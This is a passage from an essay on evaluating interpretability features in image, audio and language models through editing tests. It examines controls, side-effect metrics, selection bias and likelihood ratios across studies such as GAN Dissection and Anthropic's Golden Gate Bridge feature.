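With the SAEs that Xu and colleagues chose as the best compromise, editing the right feature made the classifier miss the style in 53.8% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro. When they edited the wrong feature as a control, the classifier missed the style in 3.5% and 1.2% of pictures, about the same as with no edit, so the control had almost no measurable effect. But the control is weaker than it seems, because the edit acts only where its feature is active, and a feature chosen for Van Gogh pictures may rarely be active in a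 mosaic. The control may therefore have changed the activations much less than the real edit did.

With other SAEs, the wrong feature had a large effect. In the worst case for each generator, it removed the style in about half the pictures, according to the classifier, while the right feature removed it in 89% and 86%. Without the control, 89% and 86% would have looked like excellent results. The problem was also visible in the preservation scores. In the SANA-Sprint case, the classifier recognised the other nine styles in only 52.6% of pictures after the edit, which suggests that the edit damaged pictures generally.

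Success varies widely between styles even when the average is good, so a claim about any one style feature needs its own test. On SANA-Sprint, the chosen SAE removed the mosaic style from every picture but neon lines from only 2.5%. On Nitro, the rates were 32.5% for mosaic and 90% for neon lines.

### A single score for both

Reporting target effect and preservation separately leaves open how to compare an edit that is strong but messy with one that is weak but clean. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, combine them in the *Editing Precision Ratio* (EPR). It uses a classifier that scores a face for 40 attributes, such as smiling, young or blond hair:

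EPR = average absolute change in the target score ÷ average absolute change in the other scores

The scores are the classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose an edit meant to add a smile raises the smiling score from −1 to 3, a change of 4. For simplicity, suppose there are only three other attributes, and their scores change by 0.5, 0.3 and 1.6. Their average change is 0.8, so the EPR is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

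The EPR doesn't depend on the direction of the wanted change or on the overall size of the changes. If the edit had lowered the smiling score from −1 to −5, the change would still be 4 and the EPR would still be 5, although the edit had done the opposite of what it should. Doubling every change gives 8 ÷ 1.6, which is also 5, even though the side effects are twice as large. Similarly, when He and colleagues increased the strength of the smile edit, the wanted and unwanted changes both grew and the ratio stayed almost constant.

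Averaging can also hide a serious side effect. An edit meant to change a person's smile could change the scores for "smile" and "male" by 4 each and leave the other 38 attributes alone. The average side effect across the 39 non-target attributes would be 4 ÷ 39, or about 0.1, and the EPR would be 39. This is an extremely good score for an edit that changed the person's apparent sex as much as their smile.

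CASL (He et al.) is a supervised method. It trains an SAE on a face generator, then trains a linear map from the SAE's features to edits that CLIP scores as closer to a phrase such as "smiling face". For each attribute, it edits with the single feature that has the largest weight in the map. The vector it adds comes from the map, not from the SAE's decoder, and the SAE feature only scales that vector. A good EPR is therefore evidence about a vector trained to produce the edit, and little evidence about whether the feature's own decoder direction would have the same effect.

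He and colleagues tested each attribute on 32 photographs and compared CASL with five image-editing methods. CASL had the highest EPR for all five attributes in their main table. Its EPR was 4.47 for smiling but only 1.06 for a big nose, so the nose score changed barely more than the average unrelated score. Raw scores for different attributes may not be on the same scale, so a ratio of 1 is not an exact threshold for failure, but the nose edit was hardly precise.

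The ranking depends on the classifier as well. He and colleagues repeated the measurement with four of them. These are the results for smiling, with the closest competitor from the main table:

| Classifier | EPR of CASL | EPR of SwiftEdit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (main results) | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 4.52 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 4.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 |

CASL leads only with the classifier used for the main results. He et al. acknowledge that the ratio depends on the classifier and recommend using it only to compare methods under the same one. Even that use seems questionable, because the choice of classifier determines which method leads.

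### Choosing the strength after seeing the scores

For each case, Xu and colleagues try all ten strengths and report the highest gain. This is useful for judging practical editing, because someone editing a picture can also try ten settings and keep the best. But it is biased upwards as evidence about a feature. If an edit had no real effect and each strength gave a random gain that averaged zero, the best of ten independent tries would still average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar pictures. Averaging over 1,000 cases does not remove it, because every case contributes its own maximum.

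The dense direction goes through the same selection, so comparing it with single features is fairer than using the raw gains alone. But inflating both gains by the same amount still moves their ratio towards 100%. If luck added a hypothetical 0.010 to each gain on SANA-Sprint, removing it would lower the best SAE's share from 86% to 81% (0.0234 ÷ 0.0288). Testing a random direction at the same ten strengths would measure the actual inflation.

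Another comparison in the same results supports this conclusion. When Xu and colleagues asked SANA-Sprint for the target picture in a new prompt, the gain was 0.0379, compared with 0.0388 for the dense direction. That gap is within the variation between random seeds, so steering did about as well as a direct request, which is surprising. One possible reason is that the dense direction had ten tries per case and the prompt had only one.

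Choosing the edit strength by its effect on the target also affects the preservation score. D-Scope reports the change outside the mask at whichever strength maximised the gain, so a strength can be chosen for a tiny extra improvement on the dress even if it does a lot of damage elsewhere. RIEBench avoids this by plotting results over a range of strengths, which lets readers compare methods at the same level of damage. A simpler remedy is to choose the strength on one set of cases and report results on another.

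He and colleagues chose their edit strengths mostly by looking at results on validation images. This keeps the choice separate from the EPR, but it also means a person has already rejected the settings that looked bad. The scores therefore describe a tuned edit, not what the feature does over its normal range.

### What the metrics can miss

An image–text network may give a high score for a crude cue. For example, a red tint over the whole crop could raise its score for "red dress" even if the cloth looked wrong. This is a particular risk for D-Scope, which uses SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, choose the strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 doesn't distinguish redness in general from a red dress, the search will favour a feature for redness, and the resulting edit will still score well. Colour and texture came out as the easiest categories, but it is hard to tell whether this is because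 the features are better there or because SigLIP 2 gives high scores more readily.

A poor edit can still get a high CLIP score. In He and colleagues' results, MasaCtrl, one of the methods they compared with CASL, had the best CLIP similarity for both smiling and big noses but preserved the person's identity worst. A face-recognition network gave a similarity of 0.193 between the faces before and after the smile edit, compared with 0.943 when the photographs went through the generator without an edit. The CLIP score reflected whether the new picture showed a smiling face, but not whether it was the same person's face.

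Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake of missing something that is still there. In some of Xu and colleagues' style experiments, the classifier assigned an edited picture to a different style although the original brushwork or mosaic pattern was still visible. Human raters can help catch both kinds of error. Ten people rated edited pictures for target change and identity in a study by He and colleagues, who report that the ratings broadly agreed with the EPR.

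LPIPS between an edited image and the original photograph also includes error from reconstructing the photograph. Passing photographs through He and colleagues' generator without any edit gave an average LPIPS of 0.169. Their edit for a big nose gave 0.191, so most of that score probably came from reconstruction. Comparing the edited image with the unedited reconstruction would isolate what the edit changed.

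When a mask limits an edit to the positions on the dress, the background is likely to change little whatever the direction represents, because the edit affects it only as later layers mix information between positions. On SANA-Sprint, the dense direction caused an average LPIPS of 0.147 outside the mask, against 0.393 for a new prompt with about the same target gain. Some of that difference must be due to the mask, so good preservation outside it is weak evidence that a feature is specific to redness.

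D-Scope does not measure preservation inside the mask, where side effects are more informative. A feature labelled "red" might also shorten the dress or turn cotton into silk. As long as SigLIP 2 still scored the result as a red dress, the target score would be high and the preservation score would not change. To detect this, a test has to check other properties of the same object, as the EPR does for faces, and report the largest unwanted change as well as the average. It could also apply the feature without a mask to see whether red appears only on the dress or all over the picture.

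## Editing tests on music and audio

Researchers can compute some properties of a sound directly from its waveform, the list of pressure values that makes up a digital recording. Scores for these properties therefore don't depend on what a network like CLIP has learned. Loudness depends on the average size of the pressure values, and pitch depends on how many times per second the wave repeats. The *spectral centroid* is the average frequency in the sound, weighted by strength, and roughly tracks how bright it sounds. A sound with equally strong components at 200 and 1,000 hertz has a centroid of 600 hertz.

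In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured one feature this way in IndexTTS2, a model that reads text aloud. Steering with the feature, which was associated with emotional speech, raised the average pitch from 168 to 191 hertz and the energy by about 16%, with no significant change in duration. These numbers describe the edit precisely, but they aren't enough to label the feature, because a higher and louder voice could be angry, happy or just raised.

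Emotion, genre and mood have no such formula, so most studies score them with a trained network. Du and colleagues used one that converts speech into an embedding, and measured how close the steered speech was to real recordings of each emotion. They compared steering with the six features most specific to the emotion, six random SAE features, and the average difference between emotional and neutral activations. Twenty people also rated how well the emotion came across, from 0 to 5.

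| Steering with | Anger score | Happiness score | Sadness score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
| Average difference | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |

For anger, the random features scored almost as well as the chosen ones. They also scored better than the other four speech systems in the comparison, the best of which reached 0.857, though listeners clearly disagreed with these scores.

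### Edits that unfold over time

A speech or music model that generates its output token by token also has to continue from its own edited output. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) show that this matters in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*. They made slower and faster copies of 500 recordings, ran them through three speech models, and used the difference between the average activations, rather than an SAE feature, as a direction for speaking rate. They compared adding a fixed amount of this direction at every token with clamping the amount in the activation to a chosen value.

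On a long sentence, the fixed addition made Qwen3-TTS speak faster and faster, while clamping reached a higher speed within a few words and held it. The fixed addition did worse at slowing speech. At a strong setting, 92% of its recordings never ended, and the *word error rate*, which compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the intended text, was 86%. Clamping at the same setting slowed the speech from 3.5 to 2.1 words per second with an error rate of 8.6%, and every recording ended.

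The direction was the same in both cases, so a failed edit is weak evidence against a feature unless the researcher has tried other ways of applying it. Averaging over a whole clip can also hide a drift like this one, so audio tests should measure the target at several points in time.

### Features in MusicGen

Singh and colleagues trained 40 SAEs on the residual streams of a small and a large MusicGen, using about 160,000 music clips and no text prompts. Each SAE kept the 32 or 100 strongest features at each position. Singh and colleagues then discarded every feature active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the validation clips. This left 4,697 features, half of them from a single SAE on an early layer. The bigger dictionaries for the large model had 65,536 features each, so the filter removed nearly all of their features.

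The language model Gemini labelled each feature by taking the audio of the ten clips with the highest average activation and describing what they had in common. Essentia, a set of music classifiers, suggested tags for the same clips. CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, scored how well each label fitted. Eighty people then chose the best label for sets of three clips and rated their confidence, which averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. Some features matched familiar categories such as baroque harpsichord, while others were harder to name, including one for single sustained notes on any instrument.

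To test steering, Singh and colleagues gave the large model the prompt "Simple melody" and added each feature's decoder direction at full strength. They counted a feature as steerable if the steered clip was closer than the unsteered clip to the feature's top ten examples, as measured by CLAP. Of 1,071 features from six SAEs, 268 passed, or 25%. The rate for individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 35%.

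This test is easy to pass. If steering had changed the similarity at random, about half the features would have passed, but only a quarter did. This suggests that steering usually made the music less like the feature's examples, perhaps because it damaged the music. Steering at full strength added the feature's highest recorded value at every token, although a feature may normally reach that value only briefly. The compounding that Verdini and colleagues found in speech could make any damage worse.

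The listening study is better evidence because it used people rather than CLAP as judges and included the random-direction control that D-Scope lacked. Ten people each heard ten sets of three clips and chose which clip matched an example of the target. Each set had an unsteered clip, a clip steered with the feature, and a clip steered with a random direction of the same length. The listeners chose the clip steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, and each of the other two 17 times.

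However, the features came from the 50 that did best in the CLAP test, while the random directions weren't selected this way. A fairer control would steer with 1,071 random directions and also keep the best 50. The study shows that some MusicGen features control what their top examples have in common, but it doesn't show how many do. It also doesn't test the written labels, because listeners matched sounds with other sounds, not with text.

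### Codec features and the independence of the score

A neural audio codec compresses a recording into a sequence of vectors, called latents, and rebuilds the waveform from them. Many generators produce these latents, which the codec's decoder then turns into sound. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on latents from the codecs DiffRhythm-VAE, EnCodec and WavTokenizer. They used about 31 hours of singing, chorales, drums, guitar and piano.

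They measured the pitch, loudness and spectral centroid (a proxy for timbre) of each moment and sorted the values into classes, 66 for pitch and 20 for each of the others. They trained linear probes to predict the class from the SAE features. Accuracy was 75 to 87% for pitch and 17 to 46% for timbre. For loudness it was 56 to 63% in EnCodec and 17 to 49% in the other two. Even the lowest figures are well above the 5% expected from guessing uniformly at random among 20 classes.

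The same probes supplied the edits. If *f* is the list of SAE feature values and *w* holds the probe's weights for the note C5, the edit towards C5 is

*f′* = *f* + α*w*

Paek and colleagues rescaled the result and decoded it into sound. In an example from a chorale, they made separate edits towards the pitch C5, a quieter sound and a brighter sound. Each edit changed the intended property more as α increased and left the others largely unchanged. They give plots and recordings of such examples but do not report scores over a set of clips.

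How independent such a test is depends on how the edit is scored. If the probe scored it, success would be automatic. The probe's raw score for C5 is *w·f* plus a constant, so before rescaling, the edit raises that score by α‖*w*‖², even if the decoder then produces silence. Measuring the pitch of the new waveform does test control, because the direction the probe uses may have no effect on the decoder's output.

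Even then, the score is not a fully independent check on the label, because Paek and colleagues' pitch tracker also defined the classes. Any systematic error in the tracker would affect both the edit and the score. High notes in the training data may also tend to be brighter or louder. A direction that mixed these properties would still pass a test of pitch alone, so the test must also measure brightness and loudness. Because *w* can combine many features, a successful edit supports the combination rather than any one feature.

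These edits also change the latents of existing recordings, so, like Daujotas's edits to CLIP embeddings, they provide little evidence about how a generator works. Paek and colleagues applied their probes to DiffRhythm, a music generator, as it turned noise into songs over 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. The probes show when each property becomes detectable, but Paek and colleagues did not edit the generator to test whether it uses the information the probes detect.

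### Steering where the text enters the model

In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) first looked for the layers where steering should work. They studied AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step, three music generators that use diffusion or a closely related method. In all three, *cross-attention* layers bring the text prompt into the computation.

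They took captions that mentioned, for example, a female voice, and wrote a second version of each with a male voice. Then they patched one cross-attention layer at a time, so that this layer received the female prompt and all the others the male one. The layer's impact is the share of the full change that this produces:

impact = gain from changing the prompt at one layer ÷ gain from changing it at every layer

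The gain is the rise in similarity between the music and the name of the concept, measured with CLAP for vocals and a similar network, MuQ, for everything else. Staniszewski and colleagues averaged the impacts over vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genres. In Ace-Step, layers 7 and 8 scored 0.29 and 0.49, and none of the other 22 exceeded 0.09. In Stable Audio Open, layers 12 to 14 scored 0.22, 0.51 and 0.12. In AudioLDM2, which has 64 layers, the main ones were between 45 and 51.

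Layers had to score at least 0.10 to be selected. Halving that threshold would increase the number selected in Stable Audio Open from three to six, so the cutoff there is somewhat arbitrary. In Ace-Step, it would add only one layer.

Staniszewski and colleagues then compared steering at these layers, at all layers, and at all layers except these. They steered along the average difference between activations for contrasting prompts. For each method, they plotted target effect against preservation at many steering strengths and computed the area under the curve. They measured preservation with LPAPS, an audio counterpart of LPIPS. The table averages the results for piano, tempo, mood and female vocals, using MuQ to measure the target effect. Higher figures are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

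| Model | Selected layers | All layers | All other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 0.406 | 0.149 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.158 |
| Ace-Step | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.021 |

Staniszewski and colleagues call the selected layers a "semantic bottleneck". The term fits AudioLDM2 and Ace-Step fairly well on average, but in Stable Audio Open, steering the other layers still produced nearly half the score. The fit also varies by concept. For tempo in Ace-Step, steering outside the two selected layers scored 0.059, more than half of the 0.111 inside them.

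Verdini and colleagues also found that probes could detect speaking rate at almost every depth of their speech models, but steering changed it only when applied to the middle layers.

The patching result helps interpret the steering result because it shows that, in these models, much of the prompt's influence on vocals or genre passes through a few layers. Steering at those layers therefore acts on a part of the model that ordinarily carries this influence. Patching does not show that the added direction matches what those layers normally output.

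### SAE directions against other directions

Staniszewski and colleagues also trained SAEs on layers 7 and 8 of Ace-Step and compared them on nine concepts with other ways of finding a direction. One alternative, AUSteer, keeps only the activation entries that differ most consistently between contrasting prompts.

| Direction, added at layers 7 and 8 | Score with MuQ | Score with CLAP | Listeners' rating (1–5) |
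|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.118 | 0.070 | 3.22 |
| Average difference | 0.104 | 0.065 | 3.32 |
| AUSteer | 0.096 | 0.063 | 3.24 |

The SAE's lead is small. The top two MuQ scores each have a standard error of 0.019, although part of that comes from differences between concepts that affect every method. In 32 listening sessions covering three of the concepts, participants rated how well the music took on the concept without losing its identity, and they slightly preferred the average difference over the SAE.

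Each SAE direction was also a sum of 5 to 500 features per layer, with the number tuned separately for each concept. The direction for mood used 500 features from layer 7, about a tenth of that layer's dictionary. As with RIEBench, a good score is therefore almost no evidence about whether individual feature labels are accurate.

The best recent audio evidence from tests of single features comes from speech. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) steered three features in CosyVoice3, using 40 voices and ten texts. Steering a feature labelled as laughter-like sounds raised a classifier's probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. A speaker-gender feature raised the probability of a male voice from 0.629 to 0.944 when steered in one direction and lowered it to 0.063 in the other. A speech-rate feature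 lengthened the average voiced duration from 4.0 to 10.6 seconds or shortened it to 2.8.

These effects are too large to be luck. But Koriagin and colleagues found candidate features by steering with them and scoring the resulting speech, so they partly selected for success. They also did not steer with random features. They report no steering result for another feature in the same layer, labelled as the sound of human laughter, so we can't tell whether the model has one main laughter feature or many that would produce laughter when steered.

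### Audio controls compared with image controls

Music tests can measure side effects in more detail than the image benchmarks do. Staniszewski and colleagues repeated their comparison with separate measures of how well an edit preserved harmony, rhythm, melody and structure. None of these measures uses a trained network. SAE directions came first on all four when MuQ scored the target effect. The measures cover the whole clip, whereas D-Scope measures preservation only outside the mask. But a mask can't confine an edit to the piano when other instruments are playing at the same time.

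Direct measurements can also check learned judges, but the check has to be strict. Staniszewski and colleagues compared MuQ and CLAP scores with the spectral centroid for mood and with the number of note onsets per second for tempo. They found correlations between 0.98 and 1, but they had first averaged all the clips at each steering strength, and any two quantities that rise steadily with strength will then correlate almost perfectly. The centroid is also a poor test of mood, because an edit that made the music brighter without making it more cheerful could raise the centroid and both learned scores.

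Random controls are more common in these audio studies than in the image benchmarks, but they aren't always a fair comparison. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, steered the age, gender and accent of recorded voices in five codecs. For each trait, they set 30 features typical of the target group to a positive value and 30 typical of the original group to a negative one. In one codec, Mimi, they also tried random features. The chosen features changed the apparent gender almost completely, while the random ones hardly changed it.

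But they changed a feature only when it was already active, and their selection method excluded rarely active features. The random features may have been active less often, which would have made the control a smaller edit. Xu and colleagues' wrong-style control had the same weakness. Singh and colleagues avoided it by giving the random direction the same length as the real one.

In Wang and colleagues' other measurements, steering generally raised the word error rate and lowered the predicted sound quality, which suggests that even the chosen features were not specific to the traits. Stronger steering also did not always increase the trait. In Mimi, stronger steering from a North American towards a South Asian accent partly reversed the initial change.

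## The argument from a successful edit to a faithful feature

An editing test on pictures or sound gives two scores, one for target effect and one for preservation. Getting from good scores to a faithful feature takes an argument with four premises:

1. Changing the feature changed the labelled concept in the output.
2. Little else changed.
3. The change acted through the model's ordinary computation.
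4. An unfaithful feature would probably not have passed the test.

If all four hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the feature is faithful.

Premise 1 is the control claim, limited to the prompts and strengths the researcher tried. Premise 2 makes that claim more precise, because a large side effect means the label is at best incomplete. Premise 3 supports the use claim. Without it, the feature could be like the instructor's pedal in the driving-school car. Premise 4 concerns the test itself and determines how strong the evidence from a pass is. It supports the uniqueness claim only if the "unfaithful" features include rival descriptions that would do the same job.

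None of the premises supports the detection claim. Evidence for that claim has to come from the data behind the label, such as the pictures in which the feature is most active. The edit tests a prediction if the label comes from those data alone, but not if the labeller has already seen the edit's effect, as in Daujotas's study.

The two scores are relevant only to premises 1 and 2. The other two premises need separate support, because an edit may work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use, and many different directions may produce the same edit.

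### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

The "probably" in premise 4 can be given a number. The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is

likelihood ratio = P(pass | faithful) ÷ P(pass | unfaithful)

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, passing the test leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the edited picture is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that faithful features pass a test 80% of the time and unfaithful ones 10% of the time, a ratio of 8. A researcher chooses one feature in advance, and earlier evidence gives its label an even chance of being right. After a pass, the odds that the label is right are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If every faithful feature passed, the ratio would rise only to 10. Halving the pass rate of unfaithful features instead would raise it to 16, which is why random directions and other controls matter so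 much.

Now suppose the researcher runs the same test on 5,000 features, only 10 of which have faithful labels. About 8 of those 10 pass, and so do about 499 of the other 4,990. A feature that passes therefore has a 1.6% chance (8 in 507) of having a faithful label. Features with faithful labels are still 8 times as likely to pass as the others, but they make up a much smaller share of the features tested.

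If the researcher publishes only the most striking of the 507 edits, readers can't tell whether the chance that its feature is faithful is nearer 89% or 1.6%. They also learn almost nothing about whether the method finds faithful features, because about 500 features would have passed even if none of the 5,000 were faithful. The likelihood ratio for that broader claim is therefore about 1. Choosing the feature in advance avoids the problem, and reporting how many features were tested and how many passed at least lets readers see it.

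In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights. Across its layers, some components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at the usual 5% significance level, although the network had learned nothing.

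A standard correction deals with that case, but it doesn't help when an effect is well above chance and no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. For editing tests, a fully random image generator would be too easy a control because it can't draw a dress. Randomising one block, which the paper also suggests, would probably be more useful.

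*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses Model-X knockoffs to apply a correction to SAE features. The method gives each feature an artificial decoy that has the same statistical relations to the other features but no link of its own to the task, then keeps the features that clearly do better than their decoys. In one analysis, it kept 129 features and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, or about 13 features. This limit applies to a feature's association with labelled data, so it supports claims about detection rather than control. An editing test could use the same idea by also steering with a decoy direction for each feature.

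### Measured pass rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports pass rates measured on small language models from the Pythia family. The researchers trained four SAEs and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. They took the 150 features with the strongest labels from each SAE and, on separate text, subtracted each feature's contribution. A feature passed if subtracting it harmed the model's predictions of the label token significantly more than its predictions of other tokens. For comparison, they removed other features from the same layer that were about equally active but had different labels, and scored them on the original feature's label token.

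Of the 405 features that could be tested this way, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls, a ratio of 90. This ratio compares correctly chosen labels with wrong ones, but it isn't exactly a likelihood ratio, because some of the 405 features are presumably unfaithful.

The figure depends heavily on the controls. Each feature had three, and the 0.5% pass rate comes from applying a majority rule to them. With only the first control for each feature, the rate is 2% and the ratio is about 22. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a single, less closely matched control per feature and differed in several other ways, 46% of labelled features and 7% of controls passed, a ratio of less than 7. The researchers made the changes after seeing that result. The labelled features' pass rate hardly changed between versions, so nearly all of the difference in the ratio comes from the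 controls' pass rate.

These controls also represent only unfaithful features whose labels are completely wrong. They give no estimate of how often a feature labeled "Monday" would pass if it actually represented any weekday.

The researchers also tried the opposite edit, switching the features on where they were normally inactive. This is closer to steering, and 65% of the features passed. But they ran no controls for this edit, so there is no control pass rate to compare the 65% with, and it may be weaker evidence than the 45%.

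The pass rates also depend on how the researchers selected the features. All the chosen features passed the labelling test, but only because the researchers had ranked them by their score on it. If they had kept only the ten strongest from each SAE, the pass rate for ablation would have been 55% instead of 45%.

### GAN Dissection

The strongest early case is *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied generators of churches, kitchens and other scenes. Most image generation has since moved from GANs to diffusion models and transformers, so its findings about those networks are now of historical interest. The experiment is still worth studying because it tested what a unit does separately from matching the unit to an object.

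For the matching, they enlarged a unit's map to the size of the picture and marked the area where its activity exceeded a threshold. A segmentation model outlined each kind of object in the same picture. They then computed the *intersection over union* (IoU) across many pictures:

IoU = area where the unit is active and the object is present ÷ area where at least one of these is true

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

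This supports detection. For control, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units *U* on and off and measured how much of an object *c* the segmentation model found each time. The *average causal effect* is

δ(*U* → *c*) = (average area of *c* with *U* on − average area of *c* with *U* off) ÷ average area of *c* in unedited pictures

"Off" means zero, and "on" means the units' average activity in places where the object is present. For example, suppose trees fill 12% of the picture with the units on, 4% with them off and 8% normally. The effect is then (12 − 4) ÷ 8 = 1. (These numbers are invented.)

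Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from the 512 in a layer. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, starting from its IoU. They adjusted the weights to increase the causal effect, with a penalty for large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

They compared the units chosen for their effect on trees with those that had the highest IoU for trees. Removing the units chosen by effect influenced trees more, so the best detectors of trees were not exactly the best controls for them. But the units chosen by IoU provide cleaner evidence for their label, because nobody had looked at the effect of an edit when choosing them, and a successful edit therefore confirmed a prediction. The other units were selected because they controlled trees. Testing them on new pictures shows that the effect is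 general, but they were still chosen for that effect.

The search also rewarded only the target effect. Its penalty limited the number and strength of the units but did not limit damage to the rest of the picture. The evidence for premise 2 is therefore separate from the search and consists mainly of pictures in which the trees disappear and the buildings remain.

The experiment on visual artefacts has a better control. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures in which each unit was most active and picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws, which took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 pictures in which these units were highly active and set the units to zero. They measured realism with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's activations on generated and real pictures, with lower scores indicating greater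 realism.

| Edit | FID | How often people preferred the edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units removed | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 49.9% |

People had no preference between the original pictures and those with random units removed. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different FID values but shows the same pattern. The FID was 52.87 before the edit, 32.11 with the artefact units removed and 52.27 with random units removed.

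This is strong evidence that removing 20 arbitrary units doesn't improve the pictures. The artefact units were also chosen by their activity, not by the effect of removing them. But they were highly active in the test pictures, so setting the random units to zero may have been a smaller edit, as with Xu and colleagues' wrong-style control. The choice of test pictures also means that the drop in FID applies to pictures prone to these flaws, not to the generator's output as a whole.

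### Doors on walls but not in the sky

Switching on 20 door units in the church generator produced a door on a wall but not in the sky. Bau and colleagues used the same values at every position, yet each new door had a size, orientation, material and style that suited its wall. Positions with windows or bricks worked particularly well, and no door appeared on trees.

One picture of a new door would fit many explanations. For instance, the units might draw a dark upright rectangle wherever they are active. But that explanation also predicts a rectangle in the sky, and it doesn't explain why a door would match its wall. Testing the edit in many places, including some where no door should appear, makes a false explanation easier to detect. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose an unfaithful feature has an even chance of giving the expected result at each of ten places, independently.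 It would give the expected result at all ten only once in 1,024 tries, on average.

The real odds are less extreme, because neighbouring places are alike and one cause can explain several refusals. In particular, the refusals may depend more on the sky than on the door units. When searching for these units, Bau and colleagues included places without a door only if setting all 512 units to their door values would produce one. Much of the sky fails that condition, so perhaps no set of 20 units from the layer would work there. A stricter test would include a second set of units that works in the sky and fails on walls. If each set succeeded only in its own place, that would rule out the explanation that edits in the sky never show up.

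The door edits also provide some evidence for premise 3. Bau and colleagues followed the edit through the later layers and found that its effect grew until layer 12, and that by layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers were evidently combining the edit with information about the surroundings, as they must also do when the generator draws a door without an edit. This makes a crude pixel effect unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether these 20 units start the process in an unedited picture.

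The results for removal are harder to interpret. In conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as essential to a scene, such as chairs in a conference room. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it would have stronger support if they had predicted which objects would be hard to remove. The search may instead have missed some of the units involved.

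Later work by Bau and colleagues gives a reason for caution about the use claim. They found a unit in the kitchen generator whose activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture had a large window. But some pictures contained windows when the unit was inactive, so the generator must have had another way to draw them.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known edit to a language model comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who used steering in 2024 to support their labels for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature they examined closely, they wanted to show that its concept is reliably present when the feature is active (half of the detection claim) and that changing the feature produces relevant behaviour (the control claim). The other half of the detection claim, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, was harder to measure.

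One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 examples of its activity on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The examples with the strongest activation were nearly all about the bridge, while those with weaker activation included other bridges and tourist attractions. As a basic check that the feature also activates when the bridge is mentioned, Templeton and colleagues tested it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they tried.

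Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also released a public version of the edited model. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, described the feature simply as the concept of the bridge in Claude's "mind".

The research report gives a better argument than the demonstration alone. Templeton and colleagues had based the label only on texts in which the feature was active, so editing the model in contexts where it was inactive provided a new test of the label. They call such results compelling evidence that their interpretations of features "line up with how they are used by the model". This claim about use also needs premise 3, because the effect of setting a feature to ten times its recorded maximum is weak evidence of what it does in ordinary use.

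They were more cautious elsewhere. They chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret, and said that these were not representative of all features. They wrote in their abstract that they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also did not claim to have found every feature. The model could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. And when clamping a feature for hatred to 20 times its maximum made the model write racist text, they noted that this did not mean it would do so in normal operation.

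Two of their less famous features make stronger cases than the bridge. One was active on many kinds of coding error but not on a typo in ordinary English. Turning it up made the model predict an error message for correct code. Turning it strongly down on code with a misspelt variable made the model predict the output the code would have given without the mistake. As with the doors, it would be hard to predict this whole pattern from a label that was only close to correct.

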